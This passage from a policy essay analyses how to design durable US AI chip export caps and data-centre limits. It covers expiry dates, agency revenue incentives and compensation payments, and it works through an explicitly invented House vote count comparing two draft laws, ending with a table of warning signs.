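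Expiry dates remove rules that survive only because someone profits from them. But they also force supporters to win a new majority, which is the hardest task for a coalition whose members have drifted apart. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a "time-bound" pause but cites Sanders's bill, which has no end date, as a strong example. Safety supporters would usually do better to put expiry dates on the exemptions and not on the limit itself, but then a badly designed limit will also continue, as the satellite controls did.

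Officials who decide on licences should not depend on revenue from the sales they approve. If BIS kept a quarter of each chip sale, every refusal would reduce its budget. Sending the money to the Treasury is better, but a president could still use it to justify more sales. Congress could avoid the problem by charging no fee and funding enforcement with a fixed annual sum. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, and a hostile Congress could cut it.

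Compensating people who lose from a restriction can weaken the campaign to repeal it. Construction unions might accept fewer data centres if the same law paid their members to build power lines. A chipmaker could receive a one-time payment based on its past sales to China, much as owners of old coal plants received free pollution permits. The payment would not depend on future sales, so it would not encourage them. But voters may object to giving public money to a rich company, and annual payments would be a target for cuts whenever Congress needed savings.

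### A chip rule at its first review

Suppose that in January 2027 Congress caps yearly chip exports to China at the computing power of 90,000 H200s, with a review two years later. Security supporters bring 130 votes in the House, cloud companies that want the chips for themselves bring 60, and safety supporters bring 40. The bill passes with 230 of 435 votes. Of its opponents, 150 want chipmakers to sell more, and the other 55 don't care much about the subject.

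By January 2029, at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, one chip can do what once took nine. The backers will probably make different demands:

- Safety supporters will ask for a cap of 10,000, so that a year's exports can do no more than 10,000 chips' worth of 2029 work, or 90,000 chips' worth of 2027 work.
- Security supporters will accept 90,000, because American developers have better algorithms too, but they will want more inspectors.
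- Cloud companies will ask for an exemption for their own data centres abroad. They will defend the cap if chips are scarce and lose interest if chips are plentiful.

Now compare two drafts of the law:

| Provision | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "American leadership in AI" | A maximum Chinese share of world compute, and no growth in what a year's exports can do |
| Cap | The agency may change it | Falls by two thirds a year unless a technical body finds slower progress |
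| Loosening | 30 days' notice | 90 days' notice and specific findings |
| Expiry | The whole law, in January 2029 | Exemptions only |
| Revenue | The agency keeps 25% of sales | None |
| Chipmakers | No support | One payment based on past sales |

If chips are scarce in 2029, the original 230 members can renew Draft A. Its cap will probably be at least 90,000, because the agency earns money from every sale it allows. If chips are plentiful, the cloud companies' 60 votes are no longer reliable, which leaves only 170 firm supporters, and the law is likely to lapse.

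The same 170 members may be enough to save Draft B. Repeal needs a majority, and only 150 members firmly support it. The other 115 would rather avoid the subject, so House leaders have little reason to schedule a vote. The cap, which has fallen to 10,000, stays in force. These vote counts are invented, but the result would be the same whenever neither side could get a majority.

Draft B would be harder to pass. Suppose the automatic cuts cost it 20 votes, because chipmakers fight them and cloud companies don't need them. It then fails with 210. A cap that halved each year might lose only 10 votes and pass with 220. By 2029 that cap would be 22,500, and a year's exports could do 2.25 times as much computing as in 2027, compared with nine times under an unchanged cap. Safety supporters should probably accept these slower cuts. Accepting an expiry date in return for faster cuts would be worse,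 because the cuts would end if the law lapsed.

Even Draft B has serious limits. Chips China has already bought would keep running, so its total compute would still grow. A president could also decline to enforce the law, and the technical body could do little about it.

### Warning signs

Supporters of real restrictions should decide in advance what would count as trouble. The table's first row assumes that the Blackwell ban becomes law in December 2026 and lasts 18 months.

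| Warning sign | Date or number that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The Blackwell ban is about to lapse | No renewal in the defence law of December 2027 |
| BIS is loosening without evidence | A chip limit above 21,000 or a volume cap above 50%, with no new military assessment |
| A training threshold has gone stale | No revision for two years |
| Revenue is influencing licences | A government share above 25%, or a budget that counts on future chip sales |
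| A company has stopped defending the rule | Two quarterly lobbying reports in a row that don't mention it |
| One party now owns the issue | No sponsors from the other party at the first committee vote |
| Data-centre opponents have settled without safety terms | Texas laws on water and electricity by mid-2027, with nothing on AI safety |
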